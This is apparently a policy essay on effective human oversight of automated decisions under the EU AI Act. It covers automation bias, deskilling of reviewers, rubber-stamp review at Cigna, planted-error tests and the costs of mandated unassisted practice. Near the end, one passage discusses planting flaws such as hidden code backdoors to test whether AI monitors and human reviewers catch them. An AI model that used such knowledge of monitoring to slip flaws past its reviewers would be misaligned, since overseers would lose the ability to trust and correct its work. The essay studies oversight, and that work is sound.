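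People sometimes disagree about what the right decision would have been. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's. If the provider has set 80 percent as its minimum for fairness, the result fails, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who considers the selection fair may be showing automation bias or sound judgment, and EU discrimination law does not rely on a fixed percentage to decide whether such a selection is discriminatory.

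Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases. Testing each oversight arrangement would be best in principle, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost. The later draft standard at least has a heading on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond telling people that the bias exists.

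The law can therefore regulate the conditions that encourage automation bias more easily than people's awareness of it. An inspector can check, for example, how many cases a hospital gives each radiologist per hour. Skill is also easier to regulate indirectly, and regulators have long tried to preserve it by counting shifts or readings. The AI Act instead requires competence directly, so somebody has to find a way to measure it.

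### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether an organisation complies. One is a checklist, with questions such as whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, whether she has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but an organisation could tick every box even if its overseers never caught a mistake.

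The alternative is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the decisions that need correcting. An organisation could also compare different arrangements, for example by giving some overseers a different kind of explanation of the system's output. Such tests provide evidence of effectiveness, but they need people trained in experimental methods, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, since a software update or a change of staff could make an earlier result out of date.

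Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive. This would save money, but it could miss a gradual loss of skill. A radiologist who qualified years ago, attended the course and has a stop button would clearly pass the checklist, so nobody would test her. An organisation could instead run a small test at fixed intervals, whatever the checklist result.

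The test would also need a part with the system switched off. Langer and colleagues describe tests of how well people oversee a working system, which is the subject of Article 14. Someone might do well in such a test by investigating only the cases the system marks as uncertain, and still be unable to take over the work if the system failed.

Langer and colleagues' short position paper reports no trial of either method, but it identifies a real risk in leaving the requirement vague. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Small businesses may avoid useful systems because they cannot tell what the law requires, while other organisations may argue after the fact that whatever they did was the best possible oversight.

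### A hospital with four radiologists

Suppose a hospital starts using a newly released AI system in September 2028 to mark possible tumours on chest X-rays. The system is high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, lists medical devices among the products to which the Act's high-risk duties apply from August 2028. The hospital assigns four radiologists to oversee the system. Each has read X-rays unassisted for ten years, takes the provider's course, and may overrule the system. In a test before the system arrives, they find 80 of 100 tumours.

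For the next five years, the radiologists never read an X-ray without the system's marks. In 2033, the hospital switches the system off and tests them again with equally difficult X-rays. They find only 60 of 100 tumours. The numbers are invented, but a case like this raises the question of whether the hospital has broken Article 26(2).

The hospital has not breached Article 26(2) if it only has to check competence on appointment. The radiologists were well qualified in 2028, and the hospital has their certificates on file. The word "assign" gives this reading some support, because an assignment can be a single act. Article 26(2) also sets no date for a further check, whereas rules on recent experience for pilots and reactor operators do. A hospital might add that the new Article 4 rules out any guarantee of an individual's knowledge.

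The rest of the text supports a continuing duty. Article 26(2) requires overseers who "have" the necessary competence, so a radiologist who has lost it no longer qualifies. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system throughout its use in order to prevent harm, and a certificate from 2028 does little to protect a patient in 2033. The duty to provide "necessary support" would also make little sense if it ended once the overseer was appointed. The disclaimer in Article 4 applies only to the duty in that article. The lawmakers weakened that general duty on AI literacy but left the stricter wording of Article 26(2) unchanged.

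The text therefore supports a continuing duty better than a one-time check. On that reading, the hospital must have competent overseers for as long as it uses the system, but it does not have to preserve the skill of these four radiologists. It could replace them with people who trained elsewhere, or stop using the system. If every hospital hired replacements instead of maintaining its own staff's skills, each could comply for a while even as the number of skilled radiologists in the profession fell.

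Which competence is "necessary" is also open to argument. Suppose the provider discloses that its system misses 5 percent of tumours. The hospital could argue that such misses are expected, so its radiologists only have to notice if the system starts to perform worse, and might not need to be able to find 80 of 100 tumours on their own. This argument is hard to reconcile with the text. Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and a radiologist who cannot judge an X-ray for herself has little basis for doing so.

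Under a continuing duty of oversight, a loss of human skill counts against using the system. A hospital with no competent radiologists, for example, cannot lawfully keep using the AI without them. The GDPR's contract exception, by contrast, becomes easier to use as human skill declines. Of the EU rules on automated decisions, the oversight duty therefore comes closest to a rule for conserving skill, although it neither sets a level of skill nor requires anyone to measure it.

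The lack of measurement could make the two readings differ little in practice. The hospital in the example discovered the decline only because it chose to run a test. Without the test, its records would have looked the same in 2033 as in 2028, and the first sign of trouble might have been a patient whose tumour everyone had missed. A hospital that fears liability has a reason not to test, since a bad result would be evidence against it.

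Some hospitals will also be exempt from the duty for years. Under the transitional rules, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a private hospital could install an unchanged 2027 model in 2030 without having to comply with Article 26(2). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, a deadline that may apply to many public hospitals.

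The Commission's guidelines on Article 26 could make the continuing duty much easier to enforce by stating that overseers must stay competent for as long as they are assigned to the role, and by recommending a yearly test with the system switched off. The guidelines would not bind hospitals as the Act does, but national governments must take them into account when enforcing it. If a hospital knew that an inspector would ask for the latest results, it would have a reason to give its radiologists regular practice without the system before the test.

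## How to tell real review from nominal review

Testing radiologists with the system switched off would show the hospital whether they can still read X-rays, but not what they do on an ordinary day, with the system's marks on the screen and a long queue of patients. A radiologist who has kept all her skill may still approve whatever the system proposes.

Review is nominal if the machine's decision would have stood even if it had been wrong. This test doesn't depend on how carefully the reviewer worked or whether the machine happened to be right. A clerk who approves 1,000 correct decisions without reading them does no damage, but her review is nominal because she would have approved 1,000 wrong ones too. Review by a colleague who spots errors but isn't allowed to correct them is also nominal. Even good reviewers miss some errors, so in practice the useful measure is the share of the machine's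 errors that a reviewer would correct.

The share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch is hard to observe, because an organisation that already knew which outputs were wrong would not need reviewers to find them. An organisation can instead examine the conditions in which its reviewers work, or plant errors and count how many they catch.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Many US states require a doctor employed by a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At the insurer Cigna, a system called PxDx checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepted for it, and marked mismatches for denial. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reports that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months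 of 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

One patient, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna's system wrongly rejected the claim as "not medically necessary", and the doctor who signed the refusal did not correct the error. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read his medical record and found the test justified.

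A single case cannot show how often Cigna's system was wrong. The former executive who developed it told ProPublica that it found claims the company had a right to deny, and most of the denials may have been correct under company policy. Even so, the review was nominal if ProPublica's account is accurate.

Cigna disputes that account in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. A doctor working that way could catch a claim that the software had matched wrongly, but might still not see the medical history that would justify an exception.

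Appeals were unlikely to expose the problem. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. PBS reported that insurers across the industry issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them. ProPublica later reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and that about 80 percent of the appealed refusals were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80 percent of all refusals were wrong.

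Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead. They alleged that their policies promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that doctors did use the system to make the decision. The judge's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects the idea that an algorithm may decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". The ruling is preliminary, and the patients still have to prove what they allege. The judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

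### Four causes and their remedies

Reviewers fail to change wrong outcomes because they lack time, authority, information or competence. Fixing one of these usually does nothing for the others.

| What the reviewer lacks | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Fewer cases per reviewer | A course on automation bias |
| Authority | Power to overrule the machine without damage to her career | More time per case |
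| Information | Access to the evidence behind the case | A second signature from someone who sees the same screen |
| Competence | Training on cases the machine got wrong, and practice without it | An override button |

Cigna's doctors were qualified but, according to ProPublica, lacked time and information, so a practice quota would not have solved their problem. Giving them more time would have been expensive. At five minutes per claim, 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for more than 70 full-time doctors.

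An employer can also save reviewers' time by sending them only doubtful cases, but the saving depends on how well the system flags its own doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost the same accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. Reviewers who see only flagged cases never see the system's confident errors, so the employer should add some randomly chosen cases.

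Formal authority may mean little if managers reward speed. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported. Staff were supposed to check the resulting debt notices and had the power to stop them, but many let notices through without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS treats this as a problem of the reviewers' intentions, but it can equally be seen as a lack of real authority, since management set the targets and could remove them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure throughput.

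Information means the evidence needed to reach the right answer. An explanation of the machine's answer is a poor substitute and can make decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily understood explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people reviewing AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, need to follow the work while it is under way because they cannot reliably catch errors from the final output.

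Reviewers who lack competence may not realise it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw an AI agent as it wrote code. The participants felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. With more time, they might have run more of the same checks. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias.

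Lack of competence is the only one of the four that is itself a loss of skill, but the other three can lead to it. A doctor who signs denials for years without opening a file is not really practising medicine, and may be a poor reviewer by the time someone gives her the file and an hour to read it.

### What studies of required reviewers have found

The best-known critique of human oversight rules is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection that all three kinds of policy assume.

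Some people trust a machine too much, and others reject its good advice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which increased detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

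In one exception, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that predicts which children are at risk. Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge has little to check such a forecast against and may never find out whether it was right, whereas a radiologist can look for the tumour herself. Green's conclusion is therefore stronger for risk scores than for X-rays. But the EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

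Green also argues that oversight rules do harm even when reviewers do nothing, because they make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to its operator. Green proposes that institutions justify and test an algorithm before they adopt it. If officials trust a system only because someone will frequently overrule it, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

A large experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre supports this emphasis on the system itself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. One group worked alone, a second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender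 and nationality, and a third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before they saw any recommendation, professionals in each country tended to prefer their own nationals, and people could overrule the fair AI to suit such preferences.

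These reviewers had full authority, and the researchers had warned them about the bias. But they had a reason to accept the generic AI's advice. The researchers paid them according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed, and the generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether reviewers will correct unfairness when doing so somewhat hurts their employer than about whether they can spot a plain mistake.

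Small changes to the procedure may help. In a University of Washington laboratory experiment, people chose among job applicants with the help of biased AI recommendations. Bias fell by 13 percent when they first took a test designed to detect unconscious bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, but most of it remained.

### When review adds errors

Review that changes outcomes can still make them worse. Suppose a system decides 400 cases and gets 4 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all and catches 60 percent of the errors, which leaves 1.6 on average. She also wrongly overturns 1 percent of the 396 correct outputs, which adds about 4 new errors. The total rises from 4 to about 5.6, even though she caught most of the system's errors.

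If she wrongly overturned only 0.25 percent of the correct outputs, she would add about 1 error, and the total would fall to about 2.6. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c·e > f·(1 − e)

With e at 1 percent and c at 60 percent, f has to be below about 0.6 percent. This gets harder as the system improves. If the system erred in 10 percent of cases, the first reviewer would cut the errors from 40 to about 20. If it erred in 0.1 percent, she would have to overturn no more than about one correct output in 1,700.

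This count treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. The first reviewer prevents 2.4 errors and adds almost 4, so her work is still worthwhile if an error she catches would have done more than about 1.65 times as much harm as one she adds. A missed cancer, for example, is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

An employer can also have a second person confirm each override. The EDPS recommends this practice, known as the four-eyes principle, for critical decisions. The first reviewer overturns only six or seven of the 400 outputs, so a second check would take little time. If the second person approved 90 percent of the justified overrides and blocked three-quarters of the mistaken ones, the total number of errors would fall to about 2.8. But the second check would not catch errors that the first reviewer missed.

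### Why agreement rates show so little

Employers and regulators often look at a reviewer's rate of agreement with the machine because it is already in the records. The table shows what this rate would be for five reviewers of the same 400 cases.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the system | Errors left on average |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99.0% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 4 |
| Overturns four cases at random without reading any | 99.0% | 7.9 |
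| Catches 60% of errors, wrongly overturns 1% of correct outputs | 98.4% | 5.6 |
| Catches 60% of errors, wrongly overturns 0.25% of correct outputs | 99.2% | 2.6 |

If a system errs in 1 percent of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99 percent of the time, but so might a reviewer who was effectively absent. Even complete agreement proves little over a short period. The system has a 37 percent chance of making no errors in a batch of 100 cases, and a perfect reviewer would then approve all of them.

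Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to judge how likely domestic violence is. Outside auditors found that officers went along with its advice 95 percent of the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment is. An auditor could tell whether the officers were exercising independent judgment only by knowing how often the system was right and whether they departed from it when it was wrong.

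Regulators in the EU and Britain treat routine agreement as a warning sign, and it is a reasonable reason to look further. But a target for disagreement would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning cases at random. The third reviewer in the table does this and leaves almost twice as many errors as someone who does nothing. Green makes the related objection that calls for frequent overrides give the appearance of quality control, while people tend to override in the wrong places.

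Time stamps and access logs are more useful, but only for ruling review out. They can show that a doctor never opened the file and so cannot have reviewed it, but a doctor who kept the file open for ten minutes may still not have read it.

### Planted errors

A more direct measure is to test reviewers with planted errors. The organisation takes cases with established answers, makes the machine's output wrong, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. The share of planted errors a reviewer catches is an estimate of the share of real errors she catches. Using known answers also avoids disputes about the right decision, which, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, make automation bias hard to prove.

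Security screening already uses this method. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments while staff X-ray items. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed each one. This keeps them alert when real threats are rare and gives them feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 30 of 50, the estimate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 percent. Narrowing this to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors. Planting one error a week would therefore be enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to reliably detect a fall from 60 to 45 percent from one year to the next. An organisation could detect such a fall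 across a team of ten by pooling their results.

A test with planted errors also has to measure how often the reviewer overturns correct outputs, since she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. This takes relatively little work, because someone else only needs to recheck the cases she overturned. But distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from one of 0.25 percent takes thousands of cases. In 400 correct outputs, those rates would produce about four mistakes and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

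*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten criteria, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberate errors. The study used how strongly participants agreed with each AI score to judge whether they had spotted an error. They caught 44 percent of 26 planted errors and wrongly doubted 10 percent of 80 correct scores.

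The experts did benefit from the AI on scores without a planted error, where their average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments and the experts were taking a second look at each video.

Whether reviewers like these would do more good than harm depends on how often the system errs. About a quarter of the scores in the analysis were planted errors, and at that rate, reversing every score the experts doubted would have removed more errors than it added. With the system that errs in 1 percent of 400 cases, reversing every doubted score would raise the number of errors from 4 to about 42. That figure is only an illustration, because the experts might well be slower to object if errors were that rare. Still, a catch rate measured in a test with many errors can't be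 assumed to hold in a workplace where errors are rare.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may differ, but a test with only inserted mistakes would not show whether they notice missing information. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

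The organisation must withdraw each planted case before it affects a patient or claimant. Staff should know that these tests take place, but not when. The results should lead first to changes in workload and training, because reviewers who expect punishment will start rejecting anything unusual, including cases they should approve.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both the AI monitors and the people who check AI agents' work. It reported in November 2026 that nobody had run or publicly shared a comparable test of the human reviewers at AI companies. The combined share would show how safe the whole arrangement is, but it could be low even if the reviewers did nothing, because the monitors might catch the flaws. To test the reviewers themselves, a company would also have to send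 some planted flaws straight to them, bypassing the monitors.

### Judging an answer and producing one

A reviewer may pass all these tests and still lose the ability to do the work herself. Making a diagnosis involves deciding where to look, thinking of the possibilities and choosing among them. A reviewer who is shown a finished diagnosis has to decide whether it fits the evidence, but seeing the answer spares her much of that other work. Bainbridge's argument about knowledge and recall implies that she will keep only the skills she uses. A conscientious reviewer therefore gets real practice at checking, but much less at searching for an answer or thinking of alternatives.

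Checking also depends on those abilities. The people who oversaw the coding agent could see its work, but to find the silent defects they had to imagine what might have gone wrong. Omissions are even harder to spot from the answer alone, because the reviewer has to know what should be there. A reviewer who no longer produces her own answers may keep catching obvious mistakes for years while missing silent defects and omissions.

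She can get more of this practice by recording her own answer before she sees the machine's. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent work, and Green lists it among the more promising ways to improve decisions made with algorithms. Comparing her first and final answers also shows whether the machine misled her, as in the proposal for mammogram readers. If her first answers get worse over the years, her employer can see her skill declining without a separate test.

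Recording an answer first does not guarantee good review. The experts in the *EduPanel* study all scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, and they still missed more than half of the planted errors. The study had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start, so it cannot show whether scoring first helped. A reviewer may also become attached to her own answer and reject a better one.

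The main drawback of having the reviewer answer first is the time it takes. Suppose checking an output takes 5 minutes, or 20 if she works out her own answer first. Checking 400 outputs would take about 33 hours, while answering first in every case would take about 133 and cancel much of the time automation saves. If she answered first in a random tenth of the cases, the total would be about 43 hours. She would get 40 cases of practice, and her employer would get 40 unassisted answers to compare with the machine's.

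For some work, it is impractical for reviewers to produce their own answer before seeing the AI's. A lawyer can decide whether a clause is enforceable before she reads an AI's opinion, but drafting a whole contract before reviewing the AI's draft would mean doing the entire job herself. She could instead list the points the contract must cover, then check the draft against her list. This would give her practice at noticing what is missing, but to practice drafting she would have to write some contracts herself.

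## The argument for a mandated minimum, premise by premise

Practice quotas, rights to human review and duties of oversight all make somebody spend time on work that a machine could do. If their purpose is to preserve oversight capacity, the case for them depends on five premises:

1. People's ability to correct or replace automated systems is worth keeping.
2. Keeping it takes regular practice without the automated aid.
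3. Organisations left to themselves will provide too little of this practice.
4. A mandated minimum would provide the right kind.
5. The gain is greater than the cost.

If the first premise is false, there is nothing to preserve, but if only the fourth or fifth is false, a society may still want to preserve the skill another way.

### When the machine is better than the expert

The first premise was easier to defend when experts were better than machines. People with PhDs answer about 65 percent of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA correctly, according to the oversight essay published by the World Economic Forum. The strongest AI model scored 39 percent in late 2023, and the leading one scored about 94 percent in 2026. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and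 those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone, which is much weaker than current models, scored 92 percent.

If a physician disagrees with a system that good, the system will more often be right. People can also do damage by overruling a machine. After a fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, automatic controls started extra pumps to cool the reactor. The operators mistakenly thought too much water was flowing and shut the pumps off, as Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

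This objection is strongest against having people check a machine's answers one at a time. Even there, a person who is less accurate overall can catch some of a better system's errors if the two make different mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Without the prompts, they found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed. With them, they found 39 percent. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so these figures do not apply to everyday screening. But the readers could catch many of the cancers that the AI missed, and using its prompts reduced the share they caught by almost half.

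People also have to decide what a system should aim at, however accurate it becomes. One US algorithm that selected patients for extra care used past spending as a stand-in for how ill they were. The algorithm was accurate at the task its designers had set, but it selected too few Black patients because hospitals and insurers spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. When researchers simulated a version based on illness itself, the Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Clinical experience helps people see that spending differs from illness, but the researchers found the problem by auditing the records of almost 50,000 patients.

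A system can also work badly for a long time without anyone noticing. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. Skilled staff can judge which patients had sepsis, but someone also has to add up the results across patients.

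As AI improves, human skill is likely to stay useful longest as a backup. When the AI system stops, the staff who take over only have to do the work better than colleagues who have lost the skill, or than nobody. A second AI system could take over instead, and for much work it would be cheaper. But it may fail at the same time as the first, for example because both depend on the same network or the same faulty records.

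The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form. As AI outperforms experts by more, human skill becomes less useful for checking individual answers, and more of its value comes from dealing with rare failures.

### Whether skill needs practice without the aid

*Deskilling dilemma* (2026), an article on AI in medicine, argues that AI does not necessarily erode doctors' skills. Their role may shift towards supervising AI and validating its output, and AI can help teach them. If that is right, doctors mainly need practice at supervision, and working without AI would maintain a skill they seldom use. Direct evidence of deskilling is also patchy. The colonoscopy studies conflict, and Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, found no direct evidence of it among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans.

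But a fallback needs people who can do the system's work, which is a different skill from supervising it. Training in supervision also has limits. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy diagnosed six cases with a language model's suggestions available. One group's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. The training did not fully protect them from erroneous suggestions, though the trial cannot show whether it helped, because there were no untrained physicians for comparison.

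The second premise is best supported for skills that people need at short notice. Pilots forget procedures within months, and a pilot whose autopilot fails cannot stop to relearn them. A tax office whose software fails may have weeks to retrain its staff while the returns wait. It needs good records of how to do the work and people who can teach it, but it may not need everyone to keep practising.

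### Whether employers would provide it anyway

A hospital that misses tumours can be sued, its insurer can charge it more, and radiologists generally want to be good at reading X-rays. Radiologists might therefore get enough practice without a law.

Liability law does less to preserve unassisted practice than it seems to. Sánchez explains that malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with what is customary in the profession. If every hospital lets unassisted practice lapse, a hospital that does so is following custom. A doctor may also be liable either for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. As AI makes fewer mistakes, the second risk grows relative to the first, so a cautious doctor has more reason to agree with the AI.

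Insurers need past claims to set prices, and few so far involve AI. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has only recently received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. An insurer could still require yearly unassisted tests as a condition of cover. It would have a stronger reason to than any one hospital, because a fault in a popular product could bring claims from many hospitals at once.

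Professional pride has had a visible effect in theoretical computer science. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, now requires authors to explain their papers on video. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee voted for this because AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee made a rule for everyone instead of relying on each author's pride, though no law required it to act.

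The third premise is strongest where one employer's practice also benefits others, as when one hospital's radiologists find a fault in software that many hospitals use. It is weaker where a firm would bear most of the damage itself, though even then the firm may provide too little practice. A crash would be a disaster for any airline, yet two of the nine airlines that US government auditors visited discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions.

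### Practising for the count

A mandated minimum may produce the wrong kind of practice. A radiologist who is 40 readings short in December could pick the easiest X-rays on the list. Her hospital can prevent this by assigning cases at random. It can also count only those in which she records her finding before she sees the AI's, and it could plant errors to check whether she is paying attention. Neither the US mammography quota nor the one for reactor operators works like this, and each of these measures gives inspectors more to check. Regulators would also still lack evidence for any particular number, which is why the FAA advised airlines against quotas for hand-flying.

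A quota can also protect jobs instead of skill. A rule meant to protect skill should require each person to practice and to take a test that some might fail. If a profession wants the quota but opposes the test, it is probably protecting jobs.

The person whose involvement a rule requires may also be blamed for failures she could do little to prevent. Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

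At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Early news reports still blamed the accident on human error. Elish gives a later example from Arizona, where an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

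A practice quota could make this worse. After an accident, a company could produce the operator's training record and argue that she should have coped. More practice would have been of limited use at Three Mile Island if the operators still could not see the water level. But people end up in the crumple zone because they must answer for live decisions, and an operator can practise on a simulator without answering for any. A law that sets a quota can also state that meeting it does not shift liability from the company to its employee.

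The fourth premise is therefore true of some possible rules but doubtful for the usual ones, which count signatures or hours.

### What practice without AI costs in breast screening

When people practice working without AI, those whose cases they practice on can get worse results. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

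Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for at least two years, and the last two rows of the table come from their paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The two groups were almost the same size.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
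| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI support cut the reading workload by 44 percent and found 29 percent more cancers. The difference in cancers that appeared between screenings could be due to chance, but the results rule out AI support being much worse on this measure. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

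At these rates, a programme that screened 100,000 women a year and withheld AI from a tenth of them would find about 14 fewer cancers and need about 9,200 more readings each year. That would be a serious burden on patients and radiologists.

But MASAI tested AI with radiologists who still had plenty of practice reading without it, so the trial cannot show how well they would do after ten years with AI always on. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they kept switching between reading with AI and reading without it. About 64 percent of the trial's readings were in the group without AI. Even in the AI group, radiologists were told to switch on the AI's marks only at the end of their own reading, though they could see the risk score from the start.

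The trial also depended on the radiologists' judgment. They were instructed to call back every woman whose mammogram the software put in its highest-risk group, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9 percent of that group. Gommers, quoted in the US health-care publication AJMC, said the study does not support replacing professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still reads each mammogram. When a software failure left 342 mammograms without an AI analysis, they received the standard reading. This was easy to arrange because the same radiologists were routinely reading other mammograms without AI.

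### When a minimum pays for itself

Suppose an organisation decides 100,000 cases a year. Its machine gets 2 percent of them wrong, and its staff, working without the machine, get 5 percent wrong. If a rule requires staff to decide 10 percent of the cases unassisted, they make 500 errors on those 10,000 cases, where the machine would have made 200. The rule therefore causes 300 extra errors a year, which have to be weighed against its benefit when the machine breaks down.

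In return, the staff will do better if the machine breaks down. Suppose it is out for about two months, while 16,000 cases arrive. Practised staff get 5 percent of them wrong, and staff who have lost the skill get 10 percent wrong, so practice prevents 800 errors. The rule breaks even if the chance of such a breakdown is 300/800, or 37.5 percent a year.

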